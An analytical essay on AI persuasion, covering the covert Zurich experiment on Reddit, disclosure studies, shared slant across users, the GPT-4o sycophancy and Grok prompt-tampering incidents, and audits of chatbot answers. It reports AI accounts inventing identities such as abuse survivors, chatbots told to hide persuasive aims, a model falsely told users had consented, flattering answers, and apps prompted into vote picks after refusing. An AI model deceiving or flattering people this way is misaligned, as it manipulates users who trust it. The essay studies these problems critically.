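In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,532 comments by 33 of the accounts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history. In 46%, it referred to the other person's identity, such as their age or politics. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Many also encouraged faulty reasoning, most often by using a vivid case to suggest that something is common. One account said it worked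 in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts, but these meetings never happened.

Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones in the same threads. They also treat the disagreement in 93% of the comments as a sign of an adversarial style, which seems unfair because the forum's rules require direct replies to disagree.

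The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it said that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said that the researchers had decided not to publish. Its ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules.

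### Why open debate was not enough

Most of the worries about private chatbots do not apply here, because the posters had asked for opposing arguments, anyone could read the exchanges, and people who disagreed could answer in the same thread. In one discussion reproduced in the draft, about paying teachers more in subjects with shortages, a reply warned that English teachers would resent better-paid physics teachers. Another comment answered that this only described a toxic English teacher.

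The experiment nevertheless drew wide condemnation. Critics could point to the forum's rules, which already banned undisclosed AI. Members were taking part on the understanding that nobody would use it on them. The researchers knew about the rule and apologised for breaking it.

Other users could also do little to counter the invented life stories, because open debate protects people much better from bad arguments than from false testimony. Someone who can rebut an argument about the law on statutory rape has no way to check a stranger's account of his own abuse, and decent people hesitate to ask for proof from someone who says he is a survivor.

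The deception was wrong even when it persuaded nobody. A poster who was not persuaded, but spent an evening writing kindly to a survivor who did not exist, still has a complaint. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the researchers wronged the forum and the marginalised groups their bots impersonated. A real survivor who posts there may now face more suspicion.

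However, concealing that a speaker is an AI is not always wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants in their contest between AI and elite debaters whether their partner was human, but those participants had given informed consent to take part in research. The Reddit users were wronged because the researchers concealed the AI without getting such consent.

Broadcast persuasion can involve the same wrong, as it would if a newspaper printed an invented letter from an abuse survivor. Conversation may make it worse, because the deceived person answers and gives the invented speaker time and sympathy. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that several scholars thought the Zurich experiment was worse than a 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed how positive users' news feeds were for a week. One of them, Casey Fiesler,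 said the Zurich experiment "felt a lot more personal". The Facebook experiment involved no invented people, though, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from addressing users one at a time.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers said their choice of setting was ethical because people on the forum ask to have their views challenged. They argued that "an unaware setting was necessary", since real manipulators would not announce themselves, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that a person had checked every comment and that none advocated a harmful position.

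The argument from realism has some force, because people who have consented to an experiment know that someone is studying them, which may change how they respond. But it explains only why the researchers hid the AI, not why they had it pose as an abuse survivor. The claim about harmless positions is also doubtful, because The Atlantic found comments arguing that there was some merit in the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. The researchers also instructed the model in their profiling software not to worry about ethics, falsely stating that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

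The moderators said they would have refused permission, but the likelihood of refusal was a poor reason for the researchers not to ask. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) suggested asking members beforehand whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. That would have kept much of the experiment's realism, though members might well have refused.

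Another reader objected that the words had the same effect whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. But members know that others use pseudonyms, which only withhold a name, and this gives them no reason to expect false evidence such as an invented history of abuse.

### Three things a chatbot could disclose

A resident could learn three things about a chatbot that discusses the tram: that it is an AI, that it is trying to change her mind, and that its operator told it to argue for the tram. Many rules require disclosure of only the first. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, and some American states have similar rules for campaign texts.

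Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little on its own to reduce persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans short texts about public policies. Some texts were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The texts moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants said they believed the labels.

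Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for a policy, and was instructed to hide its goal of persuading them. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the instruction to hide its goal.

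| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group realised this, and almost a third of the people who saw no label later remembered seeing one. On Reddit, users apparently never suspected the accounts, so they would have learned something important from a label. It would also have shown them that the accounts' life stories, including one about being 15, were invented. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results do not cover AI content in feeds, where readers may not know who wrote it.

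It is more surprising that stating the aim made such a difference, because the researchers had told every group that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people could have worked out the aim from that. People who were told the aim explicitly argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but did not become significantly angrier. They did not cut the conversation short either, although in a real campaign they might never have started it.

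This experiment cannot show which part of the third disclosure mattered, because people saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal all at once. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal would make most people wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that partly answer the question. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a short warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning did not describe what this chatbot would do. In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the AI would argue for.

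Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the warning that also stated the chatbot's position reduced it by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' overall trust in AI did not fall significantly. So people seem to become more careful once they have persuasion in mind, even if they aren't told the chatbot's position.

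### Whether less persuasion is better

A good disclosure would make people resist misleading arguments and still accept sound ones, so it should not be judged only by how much it reduces persuasion. Neither experiment tested whether people made that distinction. If the chatbot's case for the tram is accurate and fair, a disclosure that halves its effect may leave the resident worse informed. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people about the persuasive aim did not clearly weaken the effect. This may mean that disclosure reduces persuasion less when the evidence is solid, though the subject and the models were also different.

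One test for canvassers was whether their method would still work if they explained it, and the results help apply that test to the chatbot. About half of its effect remained when people saw its instructions. The other half depended on people not having its aim clearly in mind. Seeing the instructions may have made some people too suspicious, so the lost half was not necessarily illegitimate. But a campaign that hides its aim to keep that half is relying on its listeners' ignorance.

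Disclosing the chatbot's position is worthwhile even if it doesn't make people more resistant to persuasion. A resident who knows only that chatbots can be biased doesn't know which way to correct for the bias. If she knows that this one must argue for the tram, she can look for the opponents' cost estimates.

Campaigns have little reason to volunteer this information. People who saw the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. An honest campaign would lose persuasive power and goodwill, while a rival that hid its instructions would keep both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a sponsor could also lie about its purpose.

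### Moral judgements and a hidden aim

People who know they are talking to a chatbot may still not know what it has been told to do. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. The participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes about each of four such acts. The researchers had secretly instructed it to make harsh judgements more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Four other conversations were about neutral subjects, such as whether the participants preferred cats or dogs.

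Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 when they returned. Among the 26 who had also given lenient ratings, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts people had not discussed hardly changed.

The experiment was small, and its design makes the result hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. But because the comparison was a chat about cats and dogs, the experiment cannot show whether a balanced discussion of the manager's conduct would have softened people's views just as much.

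The claim that participants did not notice the chatbot's aim is weaker still. The researchers inferred it because people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Someone can notice that a speaker is pushing a view and like him anyway, so it would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

Hidden aims do not always have much effect either, as the eight-week experiment with a covertly arguing chatbot showed. But if an operator secretly told an assistant to soften its users' views of nepotism, those users would have much the same complaint as the Reddit users, whether or not their views changed. Showing them the instruction would largely meet that complaint. Disclosing instructions would not help a resident whose chatbot favours the tram because of how its developer trained it, since even the full set would not reveal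 the slant.

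## One developer's model in millions of private conversations

Training can give a model a slant even if nobody at the company knows it is there. Human advisers have unnoticed slants too, so a resident who gets a lopsided case for the tram from a chatbot is no worse off than one who gets it from a teacher. The difference appears only across many conversations, because the model can bring the same slant to every one.

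### Ten thousand teachers and one model

Suppose each of 10,000 teachers moves one class's opinion of the tram, some towards it and some against. Their influences average zero, with a spread of 5 points on a 0–100 scale. (Spread here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.) Call the number of teachers n, the spread of their individual influences σ, and the correlation between any two of them ρ. The correlation is 0 if one teacher's slant gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all the slants are identical. The average influence across all the classes then has this variance, which is the square of its spread:

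variance = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The result comes from adding the n variances, each equal to σ², to the n(n − 1) covariances between different teachers, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the total by n².

If the teachers are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 25/10,000, so the spread is 0.05 points. One model that talks to all 10,000 classes is equivalent to 10,000 teachers with the same slant, so ρ is 1, n drops out of the formula, and the spread stays at 5 points.

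| Who talks to the 10,000 classes | Correlation (ρ) | Spread of the average influence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent teachers | 0 | 0.05 |
| Teachers with slightly similar slants | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Teachers with more similar slants | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| One model | 1 | 5.00 |

The middle rows are closer to real schools, because many teachers train at the same colleges and read the same newspapers. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times as large, and recruiting more teachers barely reduces it. The formula also covers only chance differences around the average, so it leaves out any preference the whole profession shares, such as a liking for trams, which another ten thousand teachers would not correct.

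The model's 5 points describe the range of slants it might have ended up with, and a careful developer may achieve a smaller slant. But the model's slant would typically have to be a hundred times smaller than one teacher's, on every subject users ask about, to match the independent teachers. Four equally popular models with unrelated slants would reduce the spread to 2.5 points, though models that resemble one another would reduce it less.

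The formula leaves out another benefit of varied slants. Former pupils of different teachers will disagree about the tram, and can learn from each other what their own teacher omitted. Residents who have all consulted the same model will find that their neighbours agree with them, and may mistake this for independent confirmation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

How much this matters depends on how much a chatbot changes people's views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

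Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a question about the policy with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The experiment is the best available test of everyday use because its result reflects both how often a subject comes up and how persuasive the chatbot is when it does. Most earlier experiments measured only persuasiveness, because the researchers made everyone discuss the issue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

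That seems right for subjects people seldom raise. But the average effect could be small because covert arguments are weak or because few people talked about economic policy. If the subject rarely came up, the result offers little reassurance about a resident who asks her assistant about the tram the night before the vote. The estimate is also uncertain. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of almost 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin.

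The design also differs from a trained slant because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. Across a population, those shifts would partly cancel out. A model trained to favour the tram would push everyone the same way.

If half of a country's ten million voters use the same assistant, and its slant moves one in every hundred users from one side to the other, 50,000 people change their votes and the gap between the sides changes by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. That would decide only a very close election, and nobody could spot it in the results. Tadepalli argues that if AI campaigning worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls in the 2026 midterms, because they paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four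 points in key races. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect of AI advertisements, but polls that can be wrong by four points cannot rule out a one-point effect from either advertisements or an assistant's slant.

### Advice on questions people have not settled

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the case for calm. It compares models that researchers told to argue for a side with models that simply gave information. The instructed models were clearly persuasive. The others had a measurable political slant of their own but no detectable persuasive effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

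People seem easier to influence when they want help with a decision they have not yet made. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants whose adviser had only the hidden instructions still called the adviser helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics.

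Those advisers were designed to be dishonest, but a slant from training need not be dishonest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested something closer to an honest slant. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, the researchers flipped a coin to pick one of two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

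A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favoured. Its effect was weaker, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the four earlier choices largely determined the outcome. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favoured in the analysis. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the specialists justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's points and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own work than the agent's.

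A separate coin flip set the lean for each specialist, so the leans largely cancelled out across the group, as the independent teachers' did. A commercial agent would probably have leaned the same way for all fifty. Both options were defensible, so none of the specialists would have received bad advice, but a field that should contain two approaches might end up with one.

These specialists may have gone along with the agent because they had no strong preference, not because it persuaded them. The agent still had influence if the choice decides what happens to a policy. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's slant matters least on political questions where people have settled views, and most where they have no view and ask for one. For many residents, a local vote on a tram line is probably closer to the second case.

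### Flattery in private and "white genocide" in public

Two incidents in spring 2025 changed how widely used chatbots behaved in ways their companies had not approved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fairly candid account of the earlier one. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

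The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several measures, such as accuracy and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

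OpenAI's tests missed the problem for much the same reason. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. It did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and reading feedback, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that, by 30 April, he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

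The other incident involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions in public on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The company said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change apparently intended the replies, although the company did not.

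The change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that the company promised further checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI also published Grok's instructions on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Despite these measures, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July after another change to its instructions, and xAI removed the directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

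Anyone reading X could see that Grok's replies kept raising the same subject under posts about baseball and other things. A stranger could collect a dozen examples in a few minutes, until Grok began deleting them. With GPT-4o, each user saw only her own conversation. She might notice ChatGPT praising her poor business plan, but she could not tell whether it was praising everyone else's too unless other people described their chats. OpenAI could look across conversations, and it thanked the users who had spoken up.

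The two incidents also differed in how obvious the fault was, so they don't prove that public errors are always noticed sooner. Someone who asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa would have been startled in a private chat too. People noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious in a single conversation. A mild preference for the tram would be much harder to detect. No single answer would look wrong, supporters of the tram would find the model sensible, and ratings from satisfied users might reinforce the slant.

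The GPT-4o incident also complicates the formula. A flattering model agrees with both supporters and opponents of the tram, so it may not change average opinion, but it leaves each user more certain of what she already thought. Its influences on different users would therefore show almost no correlation if measured by average opinion and a high correlation if measured by confidence.

### What developers say about their influence

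Anthropic recognises the problem of correlation in the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The document lists several ways in which Claude differs from a human professional, including the enormous number of people it deals with. Also, all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Under the constitution, influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the test of whether a canvasser could explain her method to the voter. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people tell intended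 behaviour from unintended behaviour, and that this will matter more as AI gains influence in society.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies the idea to society as well as to individual users. According to the passage, a model weakens people's agency when it decides for them what a user truly wants or "what future society should choose".

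However, the Spec says models should not be passive. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that she might later regret it and help her reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. That is sensible advice for one conversation, but across hundreds of millions of users, a habit of encouraging second thoughts could make a whole society more cautious, and some angry emails should be sent. A developer cannot avoid influencing society by choosing a different default, because a model that never encouraged second thoughts would also have an effect.

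These policies make developers easier to criticise, since anyone can compare a model's behaviour with the published text. But they don't guarantee that behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The documents also leave final decisions to the companies. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other companies and users direct its models. A user can tell ChatGPT to stop flattering her, but this affects only her own conversations.

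After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands and that more people should be able to help shape it. In these statements, OpenAI comes close to conceding that a good default is not enough if one company chooses it for everybody.

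### Power that nobody meant to use

On one argument, developers need legitimacy because they can change what a model tells millions of people. Most of those people cannot see such a change, and none of them can veto it. On this view, the ability to make these changes is a form of power over them, and even developers with no political aims have to make it legitimate, for instance through rules that bind developers and a way to challenge their decisions.

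The disputed step is whether an ability counts as power when nobody intends to use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit made an influential argument that it does in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kindly master is still unfree, he argued, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his continued goodwill. Chatbot users are nothing like slaves, but the same reasoning applies. The Grok incident illustrates this, because one change in the early hours altered what the bot told everyone who asked it a question that day. X's users had been exposed to that possibility on every previous day, even though nothing had gone wrong.

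Pettit's argument fits deliberate changes better than accidents of training, since nobody at OpenAI had planned the flattery or was in a position to use it. An accident is more like a water company letting lead into its supply by mistake. Nobody accuses the company of wielding power over its customers, but because they all drink the same water, it has to test the water and let others check the results. A household with its own well doesn't have to do this. Intent affects how much blame a developer deserves, but its duty to take care depends more on how many people rely on the system. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion when it wrote about "so many people depending on a single system".

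One reply is that the power is too slight to need legitimation. Tadepalli adds an example from foreign propaganda to the evidence from elections. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Those operations, however, were posting to strangers who ignored them, whereas an assistant answers its own users. The eight-week experiment supports the reply much better. If later studies find equally small effects on other subjects, demands for political legitimacy should become more modest. But the specialists' deference to their coding agent already suggests that the reply will not hold for every kind of question.

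Another reply, which the formula fully supports, is that broadcasters have the same reach. A television channel with a million viewers also has a correlation of 1, so the formula cannot show that a chatbot differs in kind from a broadcaster. But broadcasters have had to justify their influence. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators enforced a "fairness doctrine" that required stations to cover controversial issues and to give opposing views a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. British law still requires television and radio news to be duly impartial. Newspapers escaped such rules partly because anyone could start one. Few organisations can afford to build a rival to a leading AI model, so in this respect the developers of these models resemble broadcasters. The comparison with broadcasting is therefore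 as much a precedent for regulating developers as a reason to exempt them.

The fairness doctrine also gave officials a say in what stations broadcast, and critics argued that stations avoided controversial subjects to stay out of trouble. A similar rule for chatbots could give a government influence over millions of private conversations, which would be a greater concentration of power than the one the rule was meant to fix. A developer could instead seek legitimacy without government approval of its model's answers by publishing its rules, announcing changes that affect how the model treats contested subjects, and giving outsiders a way to test and dispute them.

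The remaining reply is that users are free to leave, which does distinguish a chatbot from a government or a water company. But people leave when they are dissatisfied, and a slanted chatbot can still satisfy them. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it, and most participants in Sabour and Liu's experiment said that advisers working against them were helpful. Leaving also protects only the person who leaves. A resident who has never used the chatbot will still pay forty dollars a year for the tram if the chatbot sways enough of her neighbours to decide the vote.

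## Auditing what chatbots tell people in private

A critic who suspects a newspaper of bias can read a month of back issues and count the articles on each side. Nobody outside the company can do this with a chatbot's private answers. Even a leaked transcript would not show what the chatbot told other users, because its answers can differ between them. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a lawyer's private pitch also escapes scrutiny, but a lawyer makes far fewer pitches than a chatbot can. Fact-checking misses misleading omissions even in a newspaper, and they are harder to find when every reader gets a different version, which Restructured News' *Believe Me* warns about.

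Users can't easily detect a small slant in their own answers either, because a chatbot words its answers differently each time and some come out more balanced than others. Suppose a slant shifts the average answer by d standard deviations. A researcher who compares two independent sets of answers, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, needs about this many answers in each set:

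n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.10, n is about 1,570, which is more times than any resident will ask about the tram. Finding such a slant requires an aggregate audit, a check of many conversations or answers together for patterns that no single user could see.

### ChatGPT's answers before the 2026 midterms

In the last four days of the 2026 midterm campaign, Princeton researchers ran one of the most realistic audits so far. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent a list of questions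 through their own ChatGPT accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the effect of tariffs or a recent rally. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers gave the models all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

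Personalised answers differed in slant from unpersonalised ones by 0.12 standard deviations more than unpersonalised answers differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, and it affected slant most on questions about news. The shift towards the user's party fits a researcher's warning to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases.

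ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on in both cases, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item on the audit, quotes findings that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

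The researchers published two example answers. A Democrat who asked about Michigan's Senate race, and cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For a Republican who asked about Ohio's race and put the price of medicines first, turning memory on changed the rating from −1.5 to 0. Both answers moved towards the user's party, but the Republican's became more balanced. The average shift towards users' parties therefore does not show that memory made answers less balanced by the same amount.

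The researchers say their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The true effect of personalisation could be larger than they measured. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name, rough location and usage data, so the comparison answers were not completely impersonal. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and the parts they hid were probably among the most personal. On the other hand, people who volunteer for such a study may use ChatGPT more than most, and so have more stored in its memory.

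One of the judges came from the company under audit, but a judge that rates every answer as too far left will do so with memory on and off, so the error largely cancels out. Unfortunately, the comparison also hides any slant that ChatGPT shows to everyone. If ChatGPT favoured the tram equally for every user, the measured effect of memory would be zero. The published results show that answers depend slightly on who is asking, but not whether they all lean the same way.

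If a chatbot moved each user towards their own party, the effects would also partly cancel out in an election, much as those of flattery do. A newspaper could do the same by printing one edition for Democrats and another for Republicans, but a suspicious reader could buy both and compare them.

### What researchers can learn from each method

The Princeton team's method is one of several, and each leaves out part of what happens in a real conversation.

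| Method | Consumer product? | Real user's memory? | User's own questions? | Who decides what to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through a developer interface | No | No | No | Researchers |
| Test accounts with an invented history | Yes | No | No | Researchers |
| Volunteers' accounts | Yes | Yes | No | Researchers |
| Donated transcripts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Researchers, using what people donate |
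| Developers' summaries of usage | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer |

Many audits use the developer interface, or API, through which programmers connect a model to their own software. Its main advantage is scale. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that queried 12 models almost daily in the four months before the 2024 American election and collected more than 16 million responses. For the 2026 midterms, another MIT team built the LLM Election Observatory, which put the same questions to chatbots every few days. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that it also simulated users with different locations and party affiliations. Simulated users can show how a chatbot responds to a stated party, but they lack a real user's history of conversations with it about everyday matters such as recipes and job applications.

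Even without memory, a model can behave differently in the consumer product than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that chat products can add moderation filters and standing instructions. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) says that researchers using an API can imitate some of these settings but can't fully reproduce what consumers see. To measure the difference, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the APIs and the consumer chat interfaces, with memory off. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between two successive models, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. None of the nine tests measured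 political slant, so the gap might be larger or smaller for a question about the tram.

In October 2026, a research studio called Convovo used APIs to ask two models to pick candidates in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok picks Republicans and OpenAI picks Democrats") (Sizov, 2026) reports that the consumer apps had refused the question. But Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, later used simple prompts to get the apps to answer, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones.

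OpenAI's objection is fair, since the Princeton audit found only two recommendations in 576 answers. But a forced choice may reveal a lean that shows up more subtly in ordinary answers, for example in which issues come first. The Princeton comparison would miss such a lean if it were the same for every user. Convovo's test could detect it but could not show whether it reaches any voter.

Researchers can also test the consumer product by posing as an invented user. CyberScoop describes tests by the States United Democracy Center, a non-profit, which collected nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's search AI in six swing states. Some of the Google accounts had a history of browsing websites sceptical of elections, while others used private browsing. Researchers can vary one part of the invented history at a time, though it may not resemble any real person's.

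Only transcripts show what people ask in their own words. The Princeton participants sent prepared questions, but a voter choosing a mayor might explain what annoys him about each candidate and ask five more questions. WildChat, a dataset published in 2024, contains a million conversations that people let researchers record in return for free access to OpenAI's models. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a language model can pick out users' political messages, label what the user wants, such as information or help with writing, and score the user's ideology if the message reveals it.

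Chat transcripts rarely show how the chatbot answered other people who asked the same question. If a Democrat gets an answer that favours Democrats, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot adapted to her or would have given anyone that answer. People are also unlikely to donate the conversations in which they were most vulnerable, where influence may matter most.

### Developers' own reports

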